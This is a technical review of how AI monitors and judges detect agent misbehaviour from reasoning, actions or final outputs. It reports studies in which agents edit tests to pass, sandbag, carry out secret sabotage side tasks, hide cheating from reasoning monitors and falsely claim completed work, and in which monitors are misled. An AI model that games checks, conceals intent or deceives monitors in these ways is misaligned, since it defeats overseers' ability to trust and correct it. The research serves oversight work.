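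A monitor's score also depends on the question it is given. Wang and colleagues tell their monitor to flag a run only if the agent "explicitly states" the user's guess and uses it to justify the answer. A bare answer can't meet that condition, so a low score for a monitor that sees only the final output partly reflects the instructions. This setup measures whether the agent disclosed an influence on its answer. Using the user's guess isn't misbehaviour, so a good result doesn't guarantee that the same monitor would catch an agent editing a test.

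### Weak hints and small samples

The tester estimates the total effect from a limited number of runs, so a hint that does nothing may appear to work. Wang and colleagues ran each question four times with the hint and four times without it, and kept the questions with a positive effect. If a model gives an answer 30% of the time whether or not the hint is there, this test will show a positive effect about 35% of the time.

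An accurate monitor scores badly on a question where chance alone makes the hint appear to have influenced the model. Suppose the hint had no influence, but the model gives the hinted answer in two of four runs with the hint and one of four runs without it. The apparent minimum share of the two answers caused by the hint is 0.5, but a good monitor flags neither and scores 0. Such questions also reduce the measured difference between scopes. Suppose a reasoning monitor scores 0.9 and a final-output monitor 0.1 on questions where the hint worked. If half of the questions in the test are noise on which both score 0, their averages are 0.45 and 0.05, and the gap halves from 0.8 to 0.4.

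Tiny but real effects distort the score in the other direction. If the rate of an answer rises from 30% to 31%, the minimum share is 1/31. A monitor can then get a perfect score by flagging one in 31 of those answers, so almost any scope will appear to work.

An obvious solution is to keep only questions with a large measured effect. But some effects look large through luck, and scoring the monitor on the same runs carries that luck into the result. It inflates the minimum share, which makes the monitor look worse than it is. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe OpenAI's remedy, which selects questions on one part of the runs and scores the monitor on the rest:

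1. Run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it.
2. Randomly assign 60% of the runs in each condition (18) to selection and the other 40% (12) to scoring.
3. Keep the question if the effect in the selection runs is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
4. Calculate the score on the other runs, provided that they also show a positive effect.

A question can still pass the third step by luck, but that luck doesn't carry over to the runs that determine the score.

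The new method changed OpenAI's interpretation of a test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Late in a training run, monitorability appeared to fall, as it might if the model were learning to hide its intentions, but Guan and colleagues attribute the apparent fall to noise. The hint's average effect was falling towards zero at the same time, and many of the wrong answers weren't the one it suggested. With the new method, too few questions qualified after about step 600 for the result to be reliable.

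The method also discards many real effects. For the hint that raises an answer from 30% to 60%, the standard error with 18 runs per condition is about 0.16, so a measured effect of 0.30 would fall just short of the 0.31 threshold.

Researchers who tried the method in 2026 on three DeepSeek models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, found few usable questions. Averaged over 100 resamples of the runs, 19–24% of 90 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, qualified, as did 16–17% of 445 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Only 3–5% of 500 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, qualified, which is below the 10% that OpenAI requires before it reports a result. Depending on the model, only two to six of the MATH problems qualified in every resample.

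At 3%, a comparison of scopes on MATH would rest on 15 problems, and moving the score on one of them from minimum to maximum would shift the average by nearly 7 points. Different problems also qualify for different models, so if reasoning seems more useful for monitoring one agent than another, the difference may come from the problems rather than the agents. A stronger hint would let more problems qualify, but a hint that is strong for one model may be weak for another.

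### Tasks that should be impossible without cheating

Coding tasks offer a more direct way to establish misbehaviour. On the contradictory tasks from Zhong and colleagues, every pass counts as cheating. Ghosh ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on these tasks, and it passed 39 of 180 impossible versions. Ghosh could label those 39 runs as cheating from the test results alone, without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

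The labels for harmless runs still need checking. An AI judge in Ghosh's study flagged five of 202 supposedly honest passes on the original tasks. In three of the five, a mistake in the original benchmark had made a test contradict the task description, and the agent had changed its code to fit the test. The judge had noticed a real problem, but its flags counted as false alarms because the runs were labelled honest. If only some scopes had contained enough information to reveal the contradiction, those scopes would have seemed less precise.

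Another design sets a limit on code length or running time that no honest solution should be able to meet. The limit is a small fraction of a reference solution's length or running time, which assumes that the reference is close to the best possible. The researchers who tested the three DeepSeek models rebuilt a set of these tasks from OpenAI's public instructions and found that this assumption often fails. In one task, the reference solution had 1,317 characters and the supposedly impossible limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93.

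The model ran five times on each task. The stricter versions had tighter limits and a prompt that prohibited changes to the tests.

| Limit | Tasks | Runs | Runs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 | 250 | 24 (9.6%) |
| Length, stricter version | 50 | 250 | 10 (4.0%) |
| Running time | 25 | 125 | 24 (19.2%) |
| Running time, stricter version | 25 | 125 | 14 (11.2%) |

The original scoring counts all 72 passes as cheating. One of the researchers read them and sorted them into four categories, separating genuine solutions from hacks, and hacks with a reasonable justification from those with a poor one or none. All 14 passes in the stricter running-time tasks were genuine. A perfect monitor would have flagged none of them, so the original scoring would have given it a catch rate of zero on those tasks.

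Errors like these lower the monitor's score under whichever scope gives it the best evidence. If the monitor sees enough of the agent's work to recognise an honest solution, it clears the run, and this is scored as a miss. It may flag the same run, and be scored as correct, when all it sees is a strange, compressed line of code.

Extremely tight limits can make it unclear whether the agent cheated. In one task the reference solution had 456 characters, but the limit was 20. The agent decided that the limit was a mistake, changed it to 2,000 in the test file and wrote a working solution. The researchers lean towards calling this cheating, but they found some of the agent's arguments for such changes fairly convincing. The tasks also gave the agent no way to report the problem and ask what to do.

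When an agent's actions include a suspect edit and its reasoning offers an excuse, the label given to the run can decide which monitor scores better. If the label is "cheating", a monitor that reads only the actions and flags the edit is right, and one that reads the reasoning and accepts the excuse is wrong. If the label is "honest mistake", the result reverses. The researchers tested three definitions of cheating on the same transcripts, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the monitor each time. The score was the catch rate multiplied by the share of harmless runs cleared. On both sets of length tasks, it rose by about 17 points when they stopped counting every pass as cheating and counted only hacks with a poor justification or none.

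A tester could avoid some of these disputes by proving that a task is impossible before giving it to an agent. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) has one AI agent translate the task description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another translate the tests. Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, then verifies that no program could satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol doing the translations, the system proved a conflict in 51.1% of tasks whose tests the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

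The proof applies only to the translations. A manual audit found 52 of 60 proofs faithful to the original tasks, so relying on them would still mislabel some tasks. The method also covers only requirements on what a program should return for given inputs. It could confirm that two tests contradict each other, but it couldn't rule out a 96-character solution.

Even if a tester could prove every cheat, the cheats would cover only a narrow range of misbehaviour. All 55 unscripted cheats that Ghosh collected from impossible tasks were special cases written into the code, where an action monitor could see them. Comparing monitors only on such tasks would favour those that read the agent's actions over those that read its reasoning.

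## What monitors detect from the reasoning, the actions or the final output alone

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued that monitors could catch misbehaviour more effectively by reading a model's reasoning than only its actions. In one of their examples, an agent obeys an instruction planted on a web page, and its reasoning includes "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that had access only to the transfer might mistake it for an ordinary payment.

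Korbak and colleagues explain that training rewards a reasoning model's final answer and usually leaves its reasoning ungraded. A model can therefore learn to keep an intention to misbehave out of its answers without learning to keep it out of its reasoning. On hard tasks, the model also needs written reasoning as working memory, so some of its thinking has to appear there. On easier tasks, it may write out its thinking only from habit, which Korbak and colleagues don't regard as a robust basis for monitoring.

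They cite experiments from 2025 for the comparison with action monitoring but don't repeat the figures. Anwar and colleagues briefly mention other work from that year, which found that misleading rationalisations could distract a monitor. Newer models may also reveal less in their reasoning. Wang and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models.

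### When reasoning can beat the output

Anwar and colleagues work out what reasoning could contribute in principle. They assume that whether a run counts as misbehaviour ($Y$) depends only on the prompt ($X$) and the output ($O$), not on the reasoning ($Z$). The output is the model's final action or answer, so in the `parse_price` run it would include both the edited test and the closing report.

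Under this assumption, the best possible monitor of the output is at least as accurate as the best possible monitor of the reasoning. Let $g(y\mid x,o)$ be the probability of label $y$ given the prompt and the output. A monitor that reads only the prompt and the reasoning doesn't know which output will follow, so it has to average over the possible outputs before choosing a verdict. It follows from the paper's definitions that

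$$\mathbb{E}_{X,Z}\Big[\max_y\,\mathbb{E}_{O\mid X,Z}\,g(y\mid X,O)\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{X,O}\Big[\max_y\,g(y\mid X,O)\Big],$$

with the accuracy of the ideal reasoning monitor on the left and that of the ideal output monitor on the right.

Suppose 100 agents each write only "quicker to change what the test expects" in their reasoning, and then 70 edit the test and 30 fix the function. A monitor that reads the changed files can judge all 100 correctly, but one that reads only the reasoning can't tell the two groups apart, so it can do no better than flag all 100 and be right about 70.

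A monitor that reads the reasoning can still do better than one that reads only the output if the output doesn't settle whether the agent misbehaved. For example, if an agent handles one test case with a table of "known formats", the code is the same whether the agent meant to cheat or wrote a clumsy repair. The reasoning then contains information that even a perfect reader of the output would lack, so $I(Y;Z\mid X,O)>0$. In Anwar and colleagues' model, this quantity is always zero.

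Monitoring the reasoning can also work better than monitoring the output when the monitor is too weak to understand the output. For example, a sentence of reasoning that mentions a backdoor is much easier to understand than a backdoor spread over 500 lines of code.

The same paper limits how far a real reasoning monitor can fall short of the ideal one. Let $\epsilon$ be the average divergence between their predicted probabilities, measured as KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. Then

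$$|\text{Acc}_{\text{ideal}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{real}}|\le\sqrt{2\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon\le\text{information gap}+\text{elicitation error}.$$

The information gap measures how far the outputs the monitor expects differ from the agent's outputs, and the elicitation error measures how far the monitor's judgement of an output differs from the correct one. Even an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 allows a loss of up to 20 percentage points. Using the agent's own model as the monitor removes the information gap, because the monitor then expects exactly what the agent would do, but the elicitation error would remain. Anwar and colleagues use the removal of the information gap to explain why, in earlier work, a model trained to hide messages in its reasoning was best monitored by itself.

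Reading more can make a real monitor less accurate. The extra text may contain an excuse or a planted instruction that leads the monitor to misjudge a case it would otherwise have got right. An ideal monitor would avoid this by ignoring whatever didn't help.

The comparison between reasoning and output is harder to interpret when the reasoning copies the output. Anwar and colleagues point out that reasoning can predict the output simply because it contains excerpts from it or explains it after the fact. They propose rewarding a model for reasoning that is informative about its output, but in the extreme case the model could earn that reward by writing the answer twice. They haven't observed this, and suggest this is because models tend to reason step by step and the output isn't fully determined while the model is still writing its reasoning.

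Training can also remove evidence of cheating from the reasoning while leaving it in the output. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was trained on hard maths problems under a faulty scoring rule that gave any negative answer full marks. The model earned extra reward when a monitor found no signs of cheating in its reasoning. It learned to write reasoning that looked like a genuine attempt and then exploit the rule by submitting a wrong answer, which a monitor reading the output could still see.

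### Final answers compared with reasoning

In their study of looped models, Wang and colleagues scored monitors given only the final answer, only the reasoning, or both. They took their eight tasks from *MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,514 test cases in 19 tasks.

In five of the eight tasks, the prompt contains the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it contains information the model should use: evidence in a legal case, a fact that corrects a misleading text, or a user preference. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged whether the agent had stated the information and relied on it. Two OpenAI models also judged the logic puzzle responses, and all three judges agreed in more than 90% of cases.

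The table gives monitorability scores out of 100 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped model from ByteDance, run at its default of four passes through its layers.

| Task | Questions | Final answer only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (evidence) | 100 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Preference | 108 | 83.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Knowledge (correcting fact) | 100 | 80.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Engineering (guess) | 100 | 14.3 | 55.8 | 61.0 |
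| Science (guess) | 192 | 5.0 | 66.2 | 64.8 |
| Health (guess) | 65 | 4.2 | 55.5 | 57.1 |
| Safety (guess) | 150 | 4.1 | 28.5 | 31.7 |
| Logic (guess) | 50 | 1.1 | 73.2 | 83.4 |
| Average of tasks | | 35.9 | 72.2 | 74.7 |

(The second column counts all questions in the task. The scores use only those where the added information raised the pass rate.)

The scores confirm that Wang and colleagues' "action-only" monitor read only the final answer, although they write in one sentence of their paper that it also read the reasoning. If it had read both, it would be the same as the monitor in the last column, but it scores 1.1 on logic and that monitor scores 83.4. The researchers left out *MonitorBench*'s agent and coding tasks as too hard for current looped models, so the results don't show how well a monitor does when it reads tool calls.

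Final answers average 35.9 overall, but 86 when the prompt adds legitimate information and only 6 when it adds a guess. The prompts printed for the law, preference and knowledge tasks ask for an explanation, and a good explanation would mention the evidence or preference anyway. A model explaining its solution to a puzzle would be unlikely to cite the guess in the prompt as a reason.

For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the smaller model, the final-answer monitor's scores fell when explanations disappeared from the answers. When the model made four passes through its layers, the monitor scored 93.5 on law and 46.2 on preferences. With eight passes, it scored 31.8 and 2.6. The reasoning monitor stayed above 99 throughout. In one legal example, the final answer shrank from 109 tokens to 6, leaving only the letter of the chosen option, although the prompt still asked for an explanation. The researchers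 picked their examples to illustrate this, and not every run produced a shorter answer. For the larger model, the final-answer monitor's law score didn't fall.

How much a final answer reveals also depends on how the model writes. On the health questions, final-answer scores ranged from 0.8 for Qwen3.5-2B to 79.8 for Gemma-4-E4B, even though the prompt added the same kind of guess for each model.

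Telling a model to hide the user's guess can widen the gap between its reasoning and final-answer scores. When Nanbeige4.2-3B, another looped model, received this instruction on health questions, its final-answer score fell from 57.2 to 2.0, while its reasoning score rose from 79.9 to 100. Models often discuss such an instruction before following it. In one logic puzzle, Ouro-2.6B concluded that the user's guess was correct and then wrote, "But how to arrive at it without relying on their guess?" A warning that a monitor was watching raised the average reasoning score and lowered the average final-answer score for Nanbeige and all six conventional models in the comparison. It slightly lowered the average reasoning scores of both Ouro models. These results may overstate how well reasoning monitors work, since an agent that hides something on its own initiative has no instruction to repeat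 in its reasoning.

Reasoning also became less revealing when the smaller Ouro model did more computation internally. When the model was told to conceal the guess, its reasoning score fell from 77.9 at four passes to 41.8 at eight on logic, and from 40.8 to 23.6 on science. The pass rate didn't explain the changes across tasks. In some examples the model used the guess only to check its work, or stopped mentioning it. But looped models weren't harder to monitor overall. Nanbeige, a looped model, had an average reasoning score of 81, compared with 66 to 77 for the six conventional models.

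*MonitorBench* found that a model's reasoning revealed more when the model had to work through the added information in a structured way to answer. On some tasks without that requirement, concealment prompts reduced monitorability by up to 30%. This fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between reasoning that a model needs and reasoning that it writes out of habit. *MonitorBench* also found lower monitorability in more capable models, so scores from models as small as Ouro may overstate the monitorability of larger ones.

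The low safety scores may come from the test itself. The guess had only a weak effect on those questions, so many of the apparent influences are probably due to chance, and those chance cases lower even an accurate monitor's score.

### What changes when a monitor reads both parts

A final answer can help a monitor even when it contains no evidence of the guess. If the combined monitor flagged a logic answer only when one of the parts alone would have been enough, it could score at most 1.1 + 73.2 = 74.3, but it scored 83.4. The difference is larger for Ouro-1.4B with eight passes and instructions to conceal the guess, where the separate scores add up to 4.5 + 41.8 = 46.3 but the combined monitor scored 59.7.

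The monitor's prompt includes an instruction not to flag a run if the model gave the wrong answer, which may explain this result. A monitor that reads only the reasoning may see the model rely on the guess but find no clear final answer to check. Adding the final answer lets the monitor check it, even though that answer doesn't mention the guess. The layout of the prompts could also be responsible, since the combined prompt labels the reasoning and the response separately, whereas the reasoning-only prompt presents the reasoning as the agent's "solution".

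For most of the other models, adding the final answer lowered the average score:

| Model | Final answer only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (looped) | 53.0 | 81.4 | 75.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 48.6 | 76.9 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 47.3 | 73.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.5 | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.9 | 70.3 | 65.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.5 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 33.3 | 66.1 | 56.4 |

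The drop for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is doubtful because its combined average includes a law score of 34.91, identical to its science score. Its law scores under the two concealment prompts are 100 and 98.3, so the 34.91 is probably a copying error. If the true law score is near 100, the average would be about 74 and there would be no drop.

The other five drops could mean that a tidy, self-contained final answer leads the monitor to conclude that the guess didn't matter. They could also mean that the monitor became more accurate and stopped flagging answers that the model would have reached anyway. The monitorability score doesn't penalise false alarms, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

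METR found that giving a monitor more material can worsen its results, because some transcripts were too long for the monitor to process. METR gave these transcripts a suspicion score of zero. This affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% for DeepSeek R1. Most of these transcripts included the agent's reasoning.

### Tool calls compared with reasoning

An agent with tools can leave far more evidence outside its reasoning than a model that only answers questions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* tested monitors on 7,500 agent runs in five environments. In half of the runs, the agent had a secret side task, such as adding an administrator backdoor while setting up cloud storage. The monitors read the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool outputs, but not the agent's reasoning.

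Two monitors chosen with synthetic training data scored 0.853 and 0.866 on a partial AUROC, which here is the average catch rate over false alarm rates from 0 to 20%. Random scores would give 0.1. So monitors can detect much sabotage without seeing the agent's reasoning, at least when the sabotage succeeds.

The researchers kept a misbehaving run only if a program confirmed that the side task had succeeded, which led them to drop about 49% of the runs with a side task. Every misbehaving run that remained had therefore changed something in the environment. The test excludes runs in which an agent planned sabotage in its reasoning but failed to carry it out, and a reasoning monitor should have its greatest advantage on those runs.

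Even so, seeing the agent's reasoning helped monitors on runs whose tool calls showed no sign of the side task. The side task had succeeded in these runs, so the agent presumably accomplished it through actions that looked like ordinary work. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so the gain could be large or confined to a handful of runs.

METR measured the gain. Its agents worked on an ordinary task, such as finding the number of votes cast in an Austrian election, and secretly on a side task. METR told the monitors only about the ordinary task. It set each monitor's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate and averaged the catch rates over several monitors, counting only runs in which the agent completed the side task.

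| Agent | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 52% | 80% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (summarised reasoning) | 72% | 78% | 6 points |

METR corrected these figures in July 2026, but the summary at the top of its post still gives the outdated gain of more than 50 points for GPT-5.

Some of the 28-point difference may come from the choice of tasks and monitors rather than from the reasoning. For runs with visible reasoning, METR could use only the main tasks that were already public, and at OpenAI's request only OpenAI models monitored GPT-5's visible reasoning. There were only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and some confidence intervals for individual agent-monitor pairs were about 50 points wide. The two agents' figures also come from different sets of runs, so the smaller gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't show that its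 reasoning was less informative.

METR's examples help explain why monitors catch more when they can read the agent's reasoning. As the monitor, GPT-5 caught nearly every run in which the agent installed and ran a tool for finding security holes, or solved a puzzle that would take a person about two hours. In most of the runs it missed, the agent did the side task in its reasoning, for instance by counting the odd numbers in a short list, and its only action was to write the result to a notes file. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reasonably be expected to catch this without the reasoning.

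Monitors also missed evidence that was visible in the actions. One agent had to write the phrase "password is ladybird dragon slug" to its notes. It disguised the phrase as part of its work, searched the file to check that it was there, and then added it again. METR thinks a person would have found this suspicious. GPT-5 didn't flag the run at its medium or high setting when it couldn't see the agent's reasoning. At the high setting, it gave the run a suspicion score of 0.03, below the threshold of 0.12. In another run, GPT-4o noticed a tool for finding security holes but judged it a reasonable way to do the main task. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, these are elicitation errors, so reasoning may help partly by making it easier for a monitor to interpret actions it has already seen.

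### Where the evidence lay in each task

Monitors did better in most of these comparisons when they could see the agent's reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues expected. How much better depended on whether the task also left evidence in the agent's actions or final output.

| Task | Where the evidence lay | Which scope found it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with legal evidence, a preference or a correcting fact | Reasoning, and the final answer if it included an explanation | Reasoning alone almost always; the final answer alone only while the model explained itself | Wang and colleagues |
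| Logic, science, engineering and health questions with a user's guess | Mostly reasoning | Reasoning alone in part; the final answer alone rarely, except with a few models | Wang and colleagues |
| Maths problems, after training that rewarded satisfying a monitor | Final answer | The reasoning monitor often missed it | Anwar and colleagues |
| Side tasks that needed conspicuous tools or long work | Actions | A strong monitor caught nearly every run | METR |
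| Short calculations followed by a note | Reasoning | Monitors without the reasoning often missed them | METR |
| Successful side tasks that left no clear sign in the tool calls | Reasoning | Actions with reasoning did better than actions alone | *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* |

None of these studies tests monitors separately on the reasoning, the tool calls and the final output of the same runs. Wang and colleagues' tasks have no tool calls, while the monitors in the two agent studies received the tool calls together with the agent's other visible output. For an agent like the one that edited the `parse_price` test, readers can't tell from the published scores how much a monitor learns from the edit and how much from the closing report.

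## What happens to the verdict when one part is removed or replaced

To find out what a monitor relies on when it reads everything, a tester has to change one part of the full transcript, leave the rest as it is and see whether the verdict changes. Catch rates for separate scopes can't show this, because each scope gives the monitor a different input.

### Why the transcript should stay complete

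Language researchers met this problem earlier, in a task where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on the second sentence alone did far better than chance, because the people who wrote the examples had left clues to the answer in their wording. Critics suspected that models trained on both sentences were using the same clues and ignoring the first sentence.

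In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models ignore the first of the two sentences they are given. In one experiment, they chose 300 examples that simple models could label from clues in the second sentence. They then edited the first sentence so that the correct label changed, and kept the second as it was. For instance, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a first sentence that puts her in a green field, but follows from one that puts her in the Sahara. The model trained on both sentences gave the new label 76–90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the sixth. The model therefore usually used the first sentence, even on examples that could be labelled without it.

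Deleting part of an input is less informative than replacing it. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model may behave differently on an incomplete input simply because the input is unfamiliar. They replaced one part with the same part of a randomly chosen example and counted how often the prediction changed. GPT-3 became more accurate with more worked examples in its prompt, but its predictions changed less often after a replacement. So a rise in accuracy doesn't mean that a model is making more use of every part.

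A part of the transcript can also seem informative when tested alone but make little difference when removed. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained predictors to tell from an agent's transcript whether the run would succeed. On customer-service tasks, predictors given only the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.886. Predictors given the actions and observations scored about 0.91 with or without the reasoning. These predictors were not language models acting as monitors, but a monitor could produce the same pair of results.

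### Judges of web agents

*Gaming the Judge*, from January 2026, includes a replacement test and a removal test. Its 800 transcripts cover 659 web tasks, such as booking and shopping. Each of nine models read the task, the agent's reasoning and actions, and screenshots of the pages, then judged whether the agent had succeeded.

For the replacement test, the researchers changed the reasoning and kept the actions and screenshots the same. They measured the judgment flip rate, which is the share of failure verdicts that become success verdicts after the change. If $T$ is the original transcript of a failed run, $\tilde{T}$ the changed one and $J$ the judge's verdict, then

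$$\text{JFR}=\Pr\big[J(\tilde{T})=\text{success}\mid J(T)=\text{failure}\big].$$

Suppose a judge reads 100 failed runs and wrongly passes 20 of them. After one part of each run is removed or replaced, 16 of its 80 correct failure verdicts become success verdicts, so the judgment flip rate is 16/80, or 20%. If its other verdicts stay the same, the share of failed runs it passes rises from 20% to 36%, an increase of 16 percentage points, or 80% in relative terms.

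The researchers report in their abstract that changing only the reasoning raised false success verdicts by up to 90%, but their detailed results include larger relative rises for some judges.

A flip rate needs a baseline, because some verdicts change even when the transcript doesn't. Mohammadi's reply-only judge gave the same verdict in only 289 of 400 cases after an update to the software that ran it. Within one session, only one of 200 pairs of identical prompts got different verdicts. A tester should therefore run the original transcripts twice, in the same session as the changed ones.

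Removing the agent's original reasoning lowered recall (the share of successful runs that a judge passes) for many of the judges, by up to about 13 points for o4-mini. The published rates imply that 440 of the 800 runs succeeded and that o4-mini passed 353 of them with the reasoning, so it rejected nearly 60 more successful runs without it.

The researchers' explanation is that judges need the reasoning to interpret the actions. This is plausible for web agents, which click on page elements by ID number. A recorded click may mean little until the agent explains which button it was looking for. An edit that changes 1200.5 to 1 is much easier to understand without the agent's reasoning, so the loss might be smaller for coding agents.

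The judges might instead have become stricter. A stricter judge should also reject more of the failed runs, so a larger share of its remaining success verdicts should be correct. But that share didn't improve substantially, which suggests that the judges lost useful information.

The judges' instructions may also have contributed. The standard prompt lists the agent's thoughts among the things the judge will read, and the paper includes no separate prompt for the removal test. If the researchers kept the standard wording, some judges may have treated the missing thoughts as a sign of failure.

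The labels may also favour judges that read the reasoning, because GPT-5 labelled 500 of the 800 runs after reading the original transcripts, which included the reasoning. One person checked GPT-5's labels on 50 tasks and agreed with all of them. But the scores of two other models on those tasks imply that only two or four of the runs had succeeded, so the check is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 identifies successful runs.

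### More robust judges passed fewer successful runs

With the original reasoning in place, the nine judges differed widely in how readily they passed a run:

| Judge | Successful runs passed | Failed runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80.2% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 29.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 93.6% | 30.6% |
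| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 93.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen-3-VL-8B | 91.6% | 35.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 90.7% | 41.9% |

*Gaming the Judge* found that the judges that gave the fewest false success verdicts after the agent's reasoning was changed also recognised the fewest real successes. Measures that made judges harder to mislead, such as warning them not to trust the agent's reasoning, could lower recall by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that these measures mostly made the judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from false claims.

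If a failure verdict counts as a flag, showing the monitor the agent's reasoning involves a trade-off between catch rate and false alarms. As a monitor, o4-mini wrongly flags about 20% of successful runs when it reads the reasoning and about 33% when it doesn't.

Strictness can't explain all the differences between judges, though. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 passed the same share of successful runs, but Claude Sonnet 4 passed twice as many failed ones. GLM-4.1V passed more successful runs than Pixtral and fewer failed ones.

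### Removing or changing the final output

An agent's closing message can influence a judge even if the judge doesn't need it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents that claimed to have completed a request, such as a refund, when the database showed that they hadn't. Five judges had to distinguish about 95 of these false successes from about 105 real ones. The table gives their AUROC.

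| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | Only user requests and tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Four of the five judges scored slightly higher without the closing message. With so few transcripts, each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so the improvement may be noise, but nothing suggests that the judges needed the message.

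Advani argues that judges rate false successes as more complete than openly admitted failures because they treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent completed the task. But all five judges did this under all five prompt conditions, including the two in the table that removed the closing message, so something else in the transcripts must have contributed. For example, agents that admit failure may hand the customer over to a human, and the tool outputs could reveal that.

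A small replacement test, which Advani calls preliminary, gives more direct evidence. When Advani replaced honest admissions of failure in the closing message with confident claims of completion, the verdict flipped in roughly 20–25% of cases, for both judges and simpler trained detectors. So some verdicts depended on the closing message, but most did not change.

### Changing only the steps or only the reply

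Mohammadi's simulated support desk makes it possible to compare changes to an agent's steps with changes to its reply. When told to check each step, the 14-billion-parameter judge caught every fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged none of the 100 clean runs, although a sample of that size can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. Each step contains a short thought, a tool call and its result, so the test shows that the verdict depended on the steps but doesn't show whether it depended on the tool calls in particular.

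In another 50 runs, the agent did everything else correctly, but its reply ended with a promise that nothing in the transcript supported, such as a replacement parcel arriving on Tuesday. The same judge flagged 18% of these runs and none of the original runs without the promise. Telling the judge to assess the reply instead of checking each step made little difference. With that instruction, the promise raised the flag rate by 26 points.

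Almost all of the 18% comes from one sentence, the offer of a €10 voucher. Mohammadi used four different promises, and the judge flagged the voucher all eight times but the other three only once in 42 runs combined. A tester who had tried only the voucher would have concluded that the judge checks replies perfectly, so a replacement test needs several different replacements.

### When the verdict doesn't change

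A verdict that stays the same after a replacement doesn't prove that the monitor ignores the replaced part, because the monitor may give nearly every transcript the same verdict. In Mohammadi's study, an 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of 400 runs, so almost no change to the steps or the reply could affect its verdict.

*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges by keeping an agent's actions fixed in a simple grid world and changing the world so that the same actions lead to failure instead of success. The judges see the task, the actions and images of the run, and should pass the original version and fail the changed one. The researchers also presented the same images either as one combined picture or as separate pictures, which shouldn't affect the verdict.

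GPT-5.4 gave consistent verdicts across the two layouts only because it rejected almost everything, passing 6% of the successful runs in either layout. Qwen3-235B passed 67% of the successful runs but didn't correctly separate any of them from their failed counterparts. Gemini 3 Flash correctly separated 67% of the pairs.

GPT-4o passed 28% of the successful runs when it saw one combined picture and 78% when it saw separate pictures, so either figure alone would give a misleading idea of how it uses the images. The percentages appear to rest on only about 18 pairs per model, so small differences between models mean little, but a 50-point gap is hard to dismiss.

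Tests of a transcript monitor should include two kinds of replacement, one that changes whether the agent misbehaved and one that only rewords or reformats the part. If the monitor relies on the part for good reasons, its verdict will change after the first kind and stay the same after the second.

### An invented crossed design

None of these studies changes the reasoning and the actions both separately and together, which would allow a direct comparison of their effects. The following example is invented. A tester takes pairs of runs of the same task, one honest and one dishonest, and builds four transcripts from each pair by combining the reasoning of either run with the actions of either run. Observations stay with the actions that produced them, and the closing report is the same in all four. The monitor always reads a complete transcript and returns a suspicion score from 0 to 100.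 The mean scores are:

| | Honest actions | Dishonest actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest reasoning** | 10 | 30 |
| **Dishonest reasoning** | 65 | 80 |

Dishonest reasoning raises the score by 55 points when the actions are honest and by 50 when they are dishonest. Dishonest actions raise it by 20 points with honest reasoning and by 15 with dishonest reasoning. The average effects are

$$E_{\text{reasoning}}=\frac{(65-10)+(80-30)}{2}=52.5,$$

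$$E_{\text{actions}}=\frac{(30-10)+(80-65)}{2}=17.5.$$

Together, the contributions of the reasoning and the actions account for the full 70-point difference between the honest and dishonest runs. With two parts, the calculation is the same as for Shapley values, except that the monitor reads both parts every time. In this example, the monitor's score depends three times as much on the reasoning as on the actions.

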